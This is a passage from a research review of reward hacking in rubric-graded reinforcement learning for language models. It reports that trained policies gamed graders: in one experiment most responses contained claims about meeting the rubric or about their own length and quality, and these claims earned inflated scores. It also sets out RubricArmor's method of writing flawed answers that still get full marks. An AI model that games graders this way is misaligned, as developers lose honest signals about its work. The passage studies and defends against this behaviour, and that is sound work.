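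The team trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge late in training.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

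Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than removing none. The method also slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak in the ordinary run and 16.4 points when the program removed half the criteria. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer who could recognise the peak would gain more by stopping training there than by removing criteria.

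Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields at every model size.

### Repairing the rubric

Another approach is to look for loopholes before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present a system called RubricArmor that attacks and repairs each rubric in turn:

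1. A language model writes a bad response that should still get full marks.
2. A grader checks that it does, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect without damaging the other criteria.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

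For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. Adding a criterion for the city's location would fix this.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.09% of the time on average across nine tests, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response. In reinforcement learning with three policies, RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

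The evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is indirect. Yang and colleagues did not track a stronger grader's score during training. They point out that RubricArmor came first on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests that its gains did not come from padding. The attacker also has to predict what a policy will do, and the judge that confirms its attacks can make mistakes.

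*CARE* (2026) describes a method that repairs rubrics during training, when the ways the policy exploits them are visible. The method rewrites any criterion that has a loophole and adds a criterion when none covers the new behaviour.

### Is fine-tuning on filtered responses safer?

One round of filtering should cause less over-optimisation than reinforcement learning, because it can make a rare trick for raising the score only a few times more common, and a developer can read the selected responses before training. But filtering with the same faulty rubric still favours the same faults, and repeated rounds remove the limit on how far those faults can spread.

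*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the closest comparison, which includes a model fine-tuned on RubricHub's best-of-six answers. It scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model and 26.0 after reinforcement learning on the ordinary rubric reward. On HealthBench's own rubrics, the fine-tuned model scored 35.1 and the reinforcement learning policy scored 31.9, so fine-tuning kept the gain on those rubrics without lowering the score on the physicians' criteria.

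This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the model may simply have learned from GPT-5.1, which wrote RubricHub's answers. The test didn't include a model fine-tuned on unfiltered answers or on the policy's own best answers. Fine-tuning also lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 42.9 to 31.0, while reinforcement learning raised it to 49.8.

Fine-tuning first doesn't necessarily make later reinforcement learning safe. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then used rubric scores as the reward. By step 600 on science questions, 75.2% of the trained model's responses contained phrases about meeting the rubric or about their own correctness, structure or length. One response that stated it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria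 received full marks. When the team told the grader to give no credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The same reinforcement learning caused far fewer problems when the first stage was on-policy distillation. In that stage, the model wrote its own responses without seeing the rubric, while the larger model, which could see it, supplied probabilities for each next token. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of responses contained the suspicious phrases, and stricter grading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The habit may therefore have started with the answers the larger model wrote specifically to satisfy a rubric.

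Neither experiment compares filtering with reinforcement learning on the same model's own responses, using the same rubrics and grader. Neither filters by human ratings, so it is also unknown whether a person who reads every training response catches the faults that a model grader misses.
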